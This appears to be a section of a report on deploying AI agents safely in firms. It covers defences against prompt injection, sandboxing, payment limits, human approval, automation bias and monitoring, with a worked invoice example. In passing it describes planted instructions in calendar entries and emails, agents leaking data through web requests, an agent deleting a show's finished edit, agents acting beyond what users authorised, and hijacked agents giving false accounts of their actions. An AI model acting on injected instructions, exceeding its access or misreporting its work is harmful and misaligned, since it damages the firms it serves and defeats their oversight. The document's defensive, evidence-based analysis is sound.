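The second design is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025. It builds on Willison's earlier proposal to use two models: a privileged one that can use tools but never reads untrusted data, and a quarantined one that reads the data but has no tools. In CaMeL, the privileged model turns the user's request into a short program before the system reads any untrusted data. An interpreter then runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks the firm's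 policy before every tool use.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues illustrate the idea with a request to send today's schedule to the user's boss. The program reads the calendar, has a model format the entries, and emails the result to the boss's address. Someone who plants an instruction in a calendar entry can change what the email says, but they cannot add a step or change the recipient, because the program has already set both.

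*ORBIT* (2026) tested the two-model arrangement against attacks meant to make a group of agents write malicious software. The attacks succeeded 8.8% of the time with the arrangement and 11.2% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Quarantine removed the injected instructions but let the harmful content through. Similarly, neither design stops a fraudulent invoice that contains no hidden instructions. A firm can catch it only by comparing it with the purchase order or the goods received.

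### What the separation costs

If a firm labels its data correctly and writes the right policies, designs like CaMeL can guarantee that untrusted text never triggers an action the policies forbid. But agents then complete fewer tasks. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports that CaMeL and FIDES, a similar design from Microsoft, reduce task completion by up to 30% on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks in which attackers plant instructions in emails, files and web pages. Some tasks are hard to finish because they depend on what the untrusted material contains. For example, if a user asks an agent to work through a to-do list in an email, a program written before the email is opened can't include the items on the list.

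Later tests confirm the protection, but how much it reduces task completion varies a good deal between them. *Language-Based Agent Control* tested the rule that privileges fall to the level of the source, using AgentDojo's workplace messaging tasks and four recent models. Zhou and colleagues forced any part of the agent that read a planted instruction to carry it out, whether or not the model would have fallen for the attack. All 735 attacks on each model failed with the rule in force, compared with success rates of 16% to 42% without it. The rule also reduced the share of tasks completed under attack from 67%–76% to 40%–48%.

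That is a serious drawback, and there is reason to hesitate before accepting it, because all four models in the same experiment resisted AgentDojo's 105 ordinary attacks without any rule. The rule helps only against an attacker good enough to take control of the model. Given automated attackers such as GPT-Red, it is reasonable to plan for that when an agent can move money, but much less so when it sorts meeting notes. The size of the drawback also depends on the system's design. Zhou and colleagues' system completed roughly twice as many tasks as CaMeL when both enforced their policies.

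With a weaker model, the proportional loss in task success can be just as large. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026), controls outside a small model stopped every attack tested, but average task success fell from about 45% to 26%. An attacker who needs only the tools the agent is already allowed to use could still succeed, according to the paper.

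Kim, Trampert and colleagues (2026), in *FLOWSH*, offer the most useful comparison for a firm choosing between limits, because they ran one model, GPT-6.2 Sol, under several of them. Their system, FLOWSH, controls an agent's use of the command line. It tracks whether the data behind each command is trustworthy and confidential, then blocks only the actions that those facts make unsafe. They compared it with three *sandboxes*, closed environments with fixed rules about files and network addresses. Once the model read a planted instruction, they assumed that the attacker controlled everything it produced. These are the results when nobody was available to approve a blocked action:

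| Limit on the agent | Office tasks completed | Command-line tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everything allowed | 94% | 78% | 100% |
| Standard sandbox, with key settings protected and only common web addresses open | 76% | 65% | 8% |
| Strict sandbox, with read-only files and almost no network | 47% | 2% | 0% |
| FLOWSH | 59% | 62% | 0% |

The standard sandbox stopped 36 of 39 attacks and still left the agent useful. The strict sandbox stopped all 39, but it reduced office task completion by a further 29 percentage points and prevented nearly all the command-line work. FLOWSH also stopped every attack, with smaller reductions of 18 points in office work and 3 points in command-line work. There were only 17 different office tasks, each run three times, so the exact percentages deserve little weight.

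FLOWSH completed all 24 office-task runs that did not combine untrusted material with confidential data, but only 6 of the 27 that did. Willison calls the dangerous combination the "lethal trifecta", which *Agentic AI and Security* describes as access to sensitive data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. Removing any one of the three blocks the usual way of stealing data. A firm can therefore expect tight limits to interfere little with the work of agents that lack one of them, and should look first at redesigning the tasks that need all three.

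Kolluri and colleagues object to the way researchers usually measure how much usefulness an agent loses when it is restricted. Researchers normally compare a restricted agent working alone with an unrestricted one that takes every action freely, but a careful firm would make a person approve each consequential action by the unrestricted agent. When Kolluri and colleagues allowed neither kind of agent any human help, an agent using OpenAI's o3-mini completed 24% of tasks without tracking its data, 50% with FIDES and 59% with their own improved version. Limits of this kind can therefore increase the work an agent does alone at a firm that would otherwise have staff check everything, but they make the agent less useful at a firm that would otherwise have let it run unchecked.

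None of these tests lasts as long as a real deployment. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (2026) argues that benchmarks need longer tasks and changing conditions to measure how useful an agent remains with a defence in place. A simulation in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to expect worse results on longer tasks. It modelled groups of agents in which any agent that touched sensitive data stayed restricted afterwards. As tasks grew longer, the restrictions spread to more of the work. Confining the sensitive tools to a few agents slowed the spread but did not stop it. The simulation used no language models, so it shows how restrictions spread between agents but not how much work a firm would lose.

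### Isolation, reversible actions and outside tools

*Isolation* keeps a failure in one system from reaching others. In the agencies' example, the attacker got from the support agent to billing and refunds because the firm had not separated the three systems. The invoice agent should run where it can reach only the payment system, the purchase orders and the supplier list.

An AI system with permission only to read the web can still leak information, because each request sends out an address that can contain confidential text. Kim and colleagues mention OpenAI agents that had only this permission but still wrote to a public wiki and communicated with other agents. FLOWSH therefore treats every web request as a possible leak.

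A control can check reversible actions after an agent takes them, but it must check irreversible ones first. FLOWSH lets an agent change files freely in a temporary copy, then checks the changes before applying or discarding them. It checks network requests before sending them because they can't be undone. A firm can often make an action reversible by adding a delay. For example, if the invoice agent's payments are held until the end of the day, staff have several hours to cancel a wrong one, and the delay barely affects the supplier.

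Backups do the same for deleted data, provided the agent cannot delete them as well. According to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*, an agent with access to a production server wiped a finished season and months of work. Withdrawing an agent's access afterwards is no substitute because, as Zhou and Zhang point out, it prevents further actions but does not cancel a request already sent or retrieve information that someone has received.

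Tools from outside the firm can bring their developers' mistakes or malicious intent inside these boundaries. The agencies warn of attackers who publish malicious tools under names that resemble those of legitimate ones, and of tools that load new code while running. Agents also tend to pick tools with persuasive descriptions, which a dishonest supplier can exploit. The agencies recommend an approved list that specifies versions as well as names, because an update can change what an approved tool does. Zhou and Zhang give the example of a tool that starts forwarding data to an external service while its name and inputs stay the same. Checking each update before allowing it avoids this but delays security fixes, so the firm needs a fast route for urgent ones.

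### What staff may paste into outside AI services

Access controls on agents do not stop an employee who is allowed to read a customer file from copying it into a public chatbot. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre advises organisations to define which data staff may put into prompts. A workable rule sorts data by type and lists the services permitted for each. For example, staff might be allowed to use any tool for published material but only a service under contract for internal documents, and never to paste passwords into any tool. The contract should specify how long the provider keeps the text and whether it may train models on it.

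Software on work computers can block some of this copying, though it detects card numbers more easily than confidential plans. The written rule has to cover the rest, because nobody can get the text back once it has left the firm's systems.

### Choosing the payment cap

The right limit depends on how much the firm would lose without it and how much work it would delay. Both are easy to estimate for the invoice agent, using invented figures. Of the 100 wrong payments a month, 90 lose the firm £100 each and ten lose it £3,100 each, which gives the £40,000 total and the £400 average. The ten large errors account for more than three-quarters of the loss, so a cap on payment size will reduce losses far more than its effect on a typical invoice suggests.

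Suppose the agent may pay no more than £600 towards any invoice, and a clerk releases the rest. If the clerk spots all ten large errors before releasing more money, each loses £600. The agent still makes 100 errors that month, but the total loss is now 90 × £100 + 10 × £600, or £15,000, and the mean loss per error falls from £400 to £150.

The clerk's time costs the firm £2.50 for each invoice above the cap, so a lower cap reduces losses and raises staff costs:

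| Cap per invoice | Expected loss from errors | Invoices a clerk must handle | Cost of the clerk's time | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | £40,000 | 0 | £0 | £40,000 |
| £1,000 | £19,000 | 1,000 | £2,500 | £21,500 |
| £600 | £15,000 | 1,500 | £3,750 | £18,750 |
| £300 | £12,000 | 3,000 | £7,500 | £19,500 |

Of these, £600 is the cheapest. Lowering the cap to £300 would save £3,000 in errors but cost £3,750 in staff time. The first cap brings most of the benefit, so a firm that lacks good figures can still gain a lot from a rough cap. It can then adjust the cap as it learns how large the errors are and how many invoices are held up.

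Attacks need a separate limit, since a fraudster can split a large theft into small payments. An agent that makes 10,000 payments of £600 in a month can still lose £6 million. The supplier list restricts who can be paid, and a daily limit per supplier caps the amount each one can receive. At £2,000 a day, a dishonest supplier that manipulated the agent could take at most £10,000 in a five-day week. The firm would base that limit on how much it could stand to lose before somebody noticed.

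For ordinary errors, the residual risk with the £600 cap is 10,000 × 0.01 × £150, or £15,000 a month. This is £5,000 above the limit in the acceptance record, so the finance director still cannot sign.

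## Human review and approval

The hypothetical firm could close the £5,000 monthly gap between its expected losses and its limit by having a person check payments, but only if that person notices the incorrect ones. People who check an AI system's work often miss its mistakes. How often they do depends on what they check, how much they check and what information they can see.

### Checking before, during or after an action

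An *approval gate* is a point where the system must wait for a person's consent before acting. *Supervision* means that a person watches the system as it works and can interrupt it. *Review afterwards* means that a person examines what the system has done and corrects the mistakes.

| Check | Suits | Main weakness | In the invoice example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approval | A small number of irreversible or high-impact actions | Delays work, and people stop reading when requests are frequent | A clerk releases any amount above the £600 cap |
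| Supervision | Long tasks whose steps a person can follow | Fails when the system is too fast or the person's attention lapses | A clerk watches the agent handle a new supplier's first invoices |
| Review afterwards | High-volume work that staff can reverse | Comes too late for anything irreversible | Staff check some of the day's payments while the bank transfer is on hold |

Irreversible actions need human approval before an agent takes them. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its co-authors give the examples of resetting systems, sending data out of the network and deleting critical records. They also say that designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. An agent that has misread an invoice, for example, can't reliably judge whether a person should check it.

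People cannot supervise an agent as it works if it acts faster than they can read. Automatic limits have to contain it while it runs, and people can only review the results afterward. When a fast action is also irreversible, the firm must either require human approval first and accept the delay, or not allow the agent to take that action.

When volume is high, a firm cannot have staff approve everything. At £2.50 of a clerk's time per invoice, checking all 10,000 would cost the hypothetical firm £25,000 a month, which is more than the £15,000 it could save even if the clerks caught every error.

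Requiring human approval only for irreversible actions may create little work for reviewers. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimated that 0.8% of the actions agents took through the company's public interface appeared irreversible. The estimate came from Anthropic's own model, and nearly half the actions were in software engineering, where developers can usually restore an earlier version. The share may well be higher in other kinds of work.

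One task can include several human checks. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes Magentic-UI, an agent that uses a web browser. A person using it to buy museum tickets can edit its plan so that it uses the museums' own websites, take over the browser if the agent struggles, and give explicit approval before the agent pays.

People seem to move from approval towards supervision as they gain experience. Anthropic found that new users of its programming agent Claude Code let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and that this rose to over 40% by their 750th session. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic sees this as a sign that experienced users are still watching. But it is weak evidence that they would stop a dangerous action in time, because users most often interrupted to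 supply missing context or corrections, and next most often because Claude was slow or doing too much.

### Who does the overseeing

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight as a deliberate activity, so someone has to assign it to particular people and train them for it. Their framework has at least three layers. In *real-time oversight*, a person checks individual outputs and can stop or change them. In *systemic oversight*, people look at patterns across many outputs, which leads to changes in the system or its use. *Compliance oversight* enforces legal and contractual obligations. One person may work in more than one layer.

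In each layer, the overseer monitors the work, assesses the risk, decides what to do and intervenes if necessary. Suppose the invoice agent queues a payment of £480 that matches the purchase order, but the warehouse has recorded only half the delivery. A clerk compares the payment with the delivery record, sees that the firm would overpay, decides to stop the payment and cancels it. If this is the third such case in a week, the clerk also tells the agent's engineer, who can give the agent access to the delivery records. Otherwise, the firm would keep paying the clerk to correct the same error.

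The framework helps find gaps in who does what. When Gaube and colleagues applied it to a hiring system, they found that two people had formal responsibility for oversight and that each might leave it to the other. They tried the framework on four such cases to see whether it was practical, but did not measure whether it prevented harm. A firm can use it to assign oversight but still needs other evidence that the oversight works.

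### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer needs information, time, competence, and the authority to refuse approval without being penalized. If any of these is missing, the review may not work as a control.

The *information* given to a reviewer should describe what an action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of an agent that asks permission to run a set-up script. The request looks routine, but the script can contain any code, and the person approving it sees only its name. Similarly, the invoice clerk needs to see the invoice, the purchase order and the delivery record side by side, not just a message asking whether to pay £480. Some of the most useful information is about what the agent did not do or find. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* notes that it is hard to show a user which sources the agent never checked, or what it looked for and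 failed to find.

The firm may have to secure this information before it buys the system. *The contractual vacuum*, an article about how public bodies buy AI, argues that people without the contractual rights or technical means to understand an output are not really overseeing it.

How much *time* reviewers have depends on the size of the queue and how the firm measures its staff. *Competence* includes knowing both the work and how the AI system tends to fail. Gaube and colleagues warn that competence can decay, because people who rely on an AI system get less practice at the task they are supposed to check. The invented firm could have its clerks process some invoices from scratch each month to maintain their skill.

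*Authority* means that the clerk can hold a payment without first persuading a manager. It is easier to overlook that the clerk should face no *penalty* for refusing one. If the firm ranks clerks by the number of invoices they release, every refusal lowers their score. Gaube and colleagues give productivity targets of this kind as a reason that oversight fails. To avoid this, a firm can count a refusal as completed work and accept that some refusals will be mistaken.

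### Automation bias

Even a well-equipped reviewer can trust the machine too much. *Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that the strength of this bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that shows how strong the effect can be. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones.

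A more recent experiment is closer to checking invoices. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) showed 2,784 people ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a figure that "the AI" had supposedly taken from it, and participants had to say whether the figure was right. The researchers had written the figures themselves to control the errors. They scored each person on the last seven tables, four of which had a wrong figure.

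How many errors people caught depended on the kind of error:

| Error in the AI's figure | Share caught |
| --- | --- |
| A mistyped number, such as one with two digits confused | 82% |
| A real number from the wrong year or category | about 77% |
| A number that broke the rules for what to count | 31% |

People were good at spotting a figure that did not match the page, but poor at spotting one that matched the page but was the wrong figure to use. The invented firm's software already compares each amount with the purchase order, so the errors left for a clerk are likely to be of the second, harder kind, such as an agreed discount that the agent failed to apply.

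Beck and colleagues also tested some common remedies. A bonus for the most accurate 10% of participants made no real difference, though it was only £0.75. When participants had to type in the correct figure each time they rejected one, they rejected fewer, so they missed more errors but also raised fewer false alarms. People who were sceptical of AI did better than those who liked it. The finding about effort is the most practical for firms. If approving a payment takes one click and refusing it means filling in a form, some wrong payments will go through because refusing takes more effort.

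Good tools can make reviewers faster and more accurate. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an AI assistant on court cases in which the defendant had not responded to a claim. Reviewers had to check whether each claim met a list of legal requirements. For each requirement, the assistant pointed them to evidence they could verify, rather than giving them a conclusion to accept. Accuracy rose by 6.0% and review time fell by more than 25%.

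Reviewers also differ in how often they accept wrong AI recommendations. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), participants made an identification, saw an AI recommendation and could then change their answer. Members of the public switched to a wrong recommendation in 9.0% of cases, and cadets at the US Military Academy did so in 3.9%. The cadets differed from the public in many ways besides training, so the experiment does not show that a training course would halve the rate among a firm's reviewers.

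One reasonable objection is that many of these experiments use people with no stake in the answer. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four. Most of the nine used paid online workers or unfamiliar tasks, while the other four all used experts on work that fitted their jobs. A trial in real clinics, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, found no detectable difference between the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's help and the notes of doctors who did not. This suggests that the doctors were not simply copying the chatbot, but it does not show how many of its errors they would have caught. The radiologists, however, were experts doing a familiar task, and the wrong suggestions still misled them. A firm can expect its own staff to do better than online workers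 but should not assume that they are immune to automation bias.

### Approval fatigue and Anthropic's experiment

*Approval fatigue* sets in when approval requests arrive so often that people stop reading them, regardless of how much they trust the AI. Many eventually turn the requests off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 reports, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the request contained too little information for them to decide.

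The most detailed figures come from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). In that post, Anthropic announced that Claude Code would no longer ask most subscribers to approve each action. In auto mode, the new default, a second AI model, the classifier, blocks actions that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment, and lets the rest proceed.

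Anthropic reported that users approved 97% of Claude's single permission requests but rejected 39% of its whole plans. The high approval rate alone does not show carelessness, because most of the requests were probably safe. Users evidently engage more with a plan, which suggests putting some approval gates at the planning stage. But they may reject a plan only because they prefer another approach, so the higher rejection rate does not show that they would notice a danger in one.

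The company also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers hired through a research vendor. They worked on coding tasks in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Nothing harmful would run if the tester approved it. The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the classifier stopped 937 of them (89%).

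Testers also did worse in longer sessions. They stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people, and those who got through 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found a similar pattern over a longer period. Among 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents, approvals rose from 27.9% to 42.4% with experience, and requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. The study did not count the errors reviewers missed, so some of the change may be justified trust.

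Adding human review to the classifier would have made almost no difference in Anthropic's experiment. The classifier let 116 commands through, and the testers stopped only six of them, so the two together would have stopped 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone. If their misses had been unrelated, the testers would have stopped about 16. As with the safeguards in Anthropic's security tests, the cases that got past one layer were the ones most likely to get past the next.

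The experiment shows that a person clicking through requests can be a very weak control, even when the danger is plain. It does not establish how many dangerous commands an engineer would catch when protecting their own company's database. The testers had nothing to lose from a bad command, which probably lowered their score. The experiment also used only dangerous commands, so a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reports both kinds of error for a previous version of the classifier. That version wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's staff and missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised.

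Anthropic also reported evidence from real use. Among sessions its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker than the experiment because users chose their own mode and another AI model graded the harm.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in all these results. It sells Claude Code, agents that run longer without interruption are more useful to its customers, and it published the figures to justify the new default. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that an earlier version of auto mode missed 81.0% of the actions it should have blocked on tasks with deliberately ambiguous instructions. Even so, the gap between 13.6% and 89% is too wide to dismiss as marketing. A firm can conclude that routine approvals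 offer little protection, but not that the classifier will stop 89% of dangerous actions in its own systems.

### Green's argument that oversight can legitimise bad systems

A rule that requires a human reviewer may do more harm than good if reviewers miss most errors. Green (2021) made this case in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* after surveying 41 policy documents from around the world. The policies let governments use algorithms in decisions about matters such as bail and welfare as long as a person oversees each decision. Green first argues that most research shows people cannot oversee algorithms reliably, and that the policies rarely cite evidence that they can.

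The second claim, which follows from the first, is that requiring human review creates a false sense of security and shifts responsibility to the person with the least power over the system. When a policy treats the reviewer as the public's safeguard, an agency can adopt a faulty or controversial algorithm without fixing it. If something then goes wrong, the vendor and the agency can blame the frontline worker who approved the decision.

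Green wants an agency to justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision, with evidence that the proposed form of human oversight works, and then to obtain public review and approval before using the algorithm. He does not propose to drop human oversight or to ban algorithms.

Some scholars accept the problem but think better design can solve much of it. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) argues that oversight is effective when the overseer has the power to change the outcome, access to relevant knowledge, self-control and fitting intentions. On this view, the failures Green describes can be traced to missing conditions. Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, agrees that overseers may lack competence or have harmful incentives. He proposes designing institutions around distrust, so that they do not depend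 on each overseer being capable and well motivated.

These replies offer only limited support for existing rules. They show that oversight could work, while Green objects that organisations rely on it without checking whether it does. The experiment on court judgments supports both sides, because it identified a form of review that works and did so through testing. Green was writing about governments, and private firms have no close equivalent of public approval, but his demand for evidence also applies to them. The invented firm should not count "a clerk approves the payment" as a control in its acceptance record until it knows how many wrong payments the clerk stops.

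### Which actions should go to a person

The six cyber security agencies and Anthropic overlap a good deal in practice on human approval, though they appear to disagree. The agencies, which include the Australian Cyber Security Centre, say that no AI agent should take a high-impact action without human approval, while Anthropic has removed most approval requests from its own product. But for actions with moderate stakes, the agencies suggest approval by several AI agents instead of a person. They also recommend having a second agent check new tasks against the firm's policy. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

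They also agree that a system should refer decisions to a person when it runs into problems. Auto mode returns to manual approval after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session, and the agencies want agents to stop and ask in uncertain situations.

The agencies and auto mode differ on who decides that an action is high-stakes. The agencies want designers or operators to decide this in advance. Auto mode has some fixed prohibitions, but otherwise a model assesses each action as it comes up. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to tidy up a proposed code change has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. The person who gave the instruction knows what they meant, so asking them about consent is a good use of human attention.

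The agencies offer no evidence on how well people perform at the approval steps they recommend. A clerk who has approved 50 harmless requests may also approve a dangerous one. Automating the review of routine actions therefore makes human approval of important ones more reliable, because people have fewer requests to review. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of software developers, likewise recommends letting an agent take low-risk actions automatically, requiring approval for risky ones and prohibiting some others entirely.

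The firm should draw these lines itself rather than infer them from what its staff approve. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference, so an agent that treats it as permission may be learning from people who did not read what they approved. A firm also needs records to review actions afterwards, but *From Delegation to Action Approval* found that only 20% of developers logged or audited what their agents did.

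For the reviews that remain, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists several ways to keep reviewers from simply agreeing with the AI. Reviewers can make their own judgement before they see the AI's answer, and give a reason whether they agree or disagree, so that agreeing is no longer the easier option. The firm can limit their workload and audit a sample of their approvals. These measures take time, which is another reason to reserve them for a few important decisions.

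### Choosing which invoices to check

The invented firm starts this step with 10,000 payments a month and 100 errors, which lose £150 each on average. It can afford to have a clerk check 500 of these payments a month, or 5%, while they are on hold at the end of the day. Each check costs £2.50, so the total is £1,250 a month. An error that the clerk catches costs the firm nothing further.

If the clerk checks payments at random, 5% of the payments will contain about 5% of the errors, or five. The firm does much better by choosing the payments most likely to be wrong, such as those with a new invoice layout, an incomplete delivery or a second invoice for a similar amount. Suppose that 500 payments chosen in this way contain 60 of the 100 errors. The result then depends on how many of those the clerk notices:

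| Payments the clerk checks | Errors among them | Share caught | Errors left | Expected loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | – | 100 | £15,000 |
| 500 at random | 5 | 70% | about 97 | about £14,500 |
| 500 chosen by risk | 60 | 70% | 58 | £8,700 |
| 500 chosen by risk | 60 | 14% | about 92 | about £13,700 |

At 14%, roughly the rate of Anthropic's testers, the review saves about £1,260, which barely covers the clerk's time. At 70%, it saves £6,300 and brings the expected loss below the £10,000 limit.

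The clerk has to catch about 56% of the errors in the queue to reach the limit. Results from Beck and colleagues suggest that this is possible but far from certain. If people catch about 80% of simple slips and 31% of errors that require knowing a rule, at least half the errors in the queue would have to be simple slips for the clerk to reach 56%. The clerk may also catch a smaller share than people did in that experiment, because errors were much more common there than in the queue, where 88% of the payments are correct, and Gaube and colleagues note that people are poor at staying alert through long periods of passive monitoring. The clerk has about 24 payments to check each working day, so the firm can at least keep the sessions short.

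The firm can measure the catch rate by adding invoices with known errors to the queue, after making sure the payment software will refuse to pay them. If the clerk catches 35 of 50, the estimated rate is 70%, but the true rate could be from about 56% to 81%. That result would be barely good enough. The planted errors need to resemble real ones, including those that are hard to spot, or the test will overestimate the catch rate.

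The same test should cover the clerk who releases payments above the £600 cap. The £15,000 starting figure assumes that this clerk spots all ten large errors a month. Each missed error costs the firm another £2,500, so missing three would add £7,500 and cancel out all the savings from the targeted review. If the firm has one especially careful reviewer, that person should release these payments.

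Some random checks are worthwhile even though they cost more than they save. Targeted review never selects the payments that contain forty of the errors each month, and only a random sample can show whether that number is growing. Random checks can also catch a fraudster who has worked out how to avoid the targeted review.

The finance director can therefore accept the risk of ordinary errors if tests indicate that the clerk catches 70% of them. That would leave 58 errors and an expected loss of £8,700 a month. If the clerk performs like Anthropic's testers, the expected loss is about £13,700 a month, and the agent should go back to drafting payments.

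## Monitoring a system in use

The finance director's figure of £8,700 a month depends on the invoice agent still paying 1% of invoices wrongly and the clerk still catching 70% of the errors in the queue. Either rate could change, for example if a large supplier redesigns its invoices or the provider replaces the model behind the agent. *Drift* is a change over time in a system's inputs or behaviour that makes earlier test results unreliable. To notice drift and act on it, the firm has to record what the agent does, calculate a few figures from the records and assign someone to respond when a figure changes.

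### What to record

When a payment goes wrong, staff need to be able to reconstruct it. Five kinds of record make this possible:

| Record | For one £480 payment | Question it helps to answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inputs | The invoice, purchase order and supplier entry that the agent read | Did the agent misread a good invoice, or correctly read a bad one? |
| Outputs | The supplier, amount and order number that the agent chose | Was the decision right? |
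| Tool calls | Each look-up and payment request, with the reply | Did a retry pay the supplier twice? |
| Permission changes | Who raised the agent's daily limit, and when | Did the agent have access it should not have had? |
| Human overrides | The clerk cut the payment to £240 because half the goods were missing | What kinds of error does the agent make? |

Each entry also needs the time, the model's version and a reference number shared by all the records for that invoice. Without the shared number, staff have to match entries from the agent, the payment system and the bank by hand. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) also recommends keeping a dated record of changes to the model, its safeguards and its tools. If errors double the day after the provider changes the model, the firm can see this from the record and check that change first.

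Firms can easily record overrides badly. A clerk who corrects an amount supplies the right answer without extra work, but a log that shows only "cancelled" loses most of its value. A short list of reasons, such as wrong amount, duplicate or missing goods, lets the clerk record the cause with one click.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its co-authors also recommend logging the agent's memory and written reasoning, and flagging cases where its stated intention differs from what it did. Because a faulty or hijacked agent may give a false account of its actions, they recommend several independent monitoring systems that compare the agent's reports with the system logs. Sidhu and colleagues want logs to be tamper-evident. A common method is to store with each entry a code calculated from that entry and the previous code, so that if someone alters an old entry, the codes no longer match.

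### A measure for each of NIST's six categories

The NIST report *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, March 2026) divides monitoring into six categories. The measures below are examples for the invented firm and do not come from NIST.

| Category | What it covers | A measure for the invoice agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Wrong payments per 1,000 in a random sample |
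| Operational | Whether the service stays consistent across its infrastructure | Share of invoices the agent processes within a day |
| Human factors | How people and the system work together | Share of planted errors that the clerk catches |
| Security | Exposure to attack and misuse | Refused requests to pay accounts missing from the supplier list |
| Compliance | Adherence to laws, standards and other rules | Share of payments above £600 with a clerk's recorded approval |
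| Large-scale impacts | Wider effects on people | Small suppliers still unpaid 30 days after an agent error |

A firm needs more than one of these measures because an agent can do well on some and fail on others. It could process every invoice within a day and still pay a fifth of them wrongly. The right measure also depends on the use. For an AI system that screens job applicants, *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) suggests logging the time between the first sign of a risk and the suspension of the system, so that the employer can show it acted without undue delay.

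The tests a firm ran before launch are a good source of measures. *Litmus* (2026) describes a tool for drafting evaluation and monitoring plans. The tool pairs each test measure with one that the firm can track in use and flags any without a match. The invented firm measured an error rate on 3,000 draft payments, so it should keep measuring that rate, with the same definition of an error.

### How NIST reached its findings

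NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation began with 23 papers and a draft list of categories. In April and May 2025 it held three separate online workshops for 33 federal staff, 26 outside experts and 157 people through the NIST AI Consortium. Elsewhere the report gives the total number of participants as over 250. Two reviewers sorted the participants' statements by theme, and the literature review grew to 87 papers, none later than June 2025.

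NIST's announcement, *New Report*, describes the report's main contribution as documenting challenges and reporting experts' views. The report is therefore good evidence of what people who monitor AI systems find difficult, but it does not measure how often each difficulty occurs or test any remedy. The organisers invited only people with some insight into monitoring to the two smaller workshops, so firms that do no monitoring probably had little say.

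Monitoring is difficult partly because *ground truth*, the correct answer against which to judge an output, is often late, expensive or unavailable. Drift is hard to detect, and logs are scattered across systems that different teams or companies run. Deployers can see little of a provider's model or the data behind it. Monitoring also takes money and skilled staff, and participants said that some firms avoid it because of the cost. Firms have weak incentives to monitor, since customers may not pay extra for it and a firm may gain nothing by reporting its own incidents.

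### What researchers have published since

Later work has made some progress on missing ground truth. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026), published after the NIST report's literature search had ended, combines a few human judgements with many made by a model. In a test on a question-answering system, the error rate passed the allowed level at step 280. The combined method raised an alarm at about step 500, compared with about step 530 for human judgements alone. The gain was small, but the method also kept false alarms below its 15% target.

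*Nautilus Compass* (2026) monitors an agent without access to the supplier's model, by comparing the requests the agent receives with examples of acceptable and unacceptable tasks. Users mark each alert as true or false, and the system adds the marked cases to its examples. *Nautilus Compass* set its alert thresholds using only 100 artificial requests, so a firm would need to test it on its own work before relying on it. A simpler check is to run the same 200 old invoices through the agent every week. Because the inputs stay the same, a clear fall in accuracy suggests a problem with the model, its instructions or its tools.

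Scattered logs remain a problem. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 academic and industry sources and found none that covered a whole system, from the incoming data through the model and the agent's actions to the servers and the effect on the business. The most common complaint, made in 31 sources, was that it was hard to trace a fault to the component that caused it.

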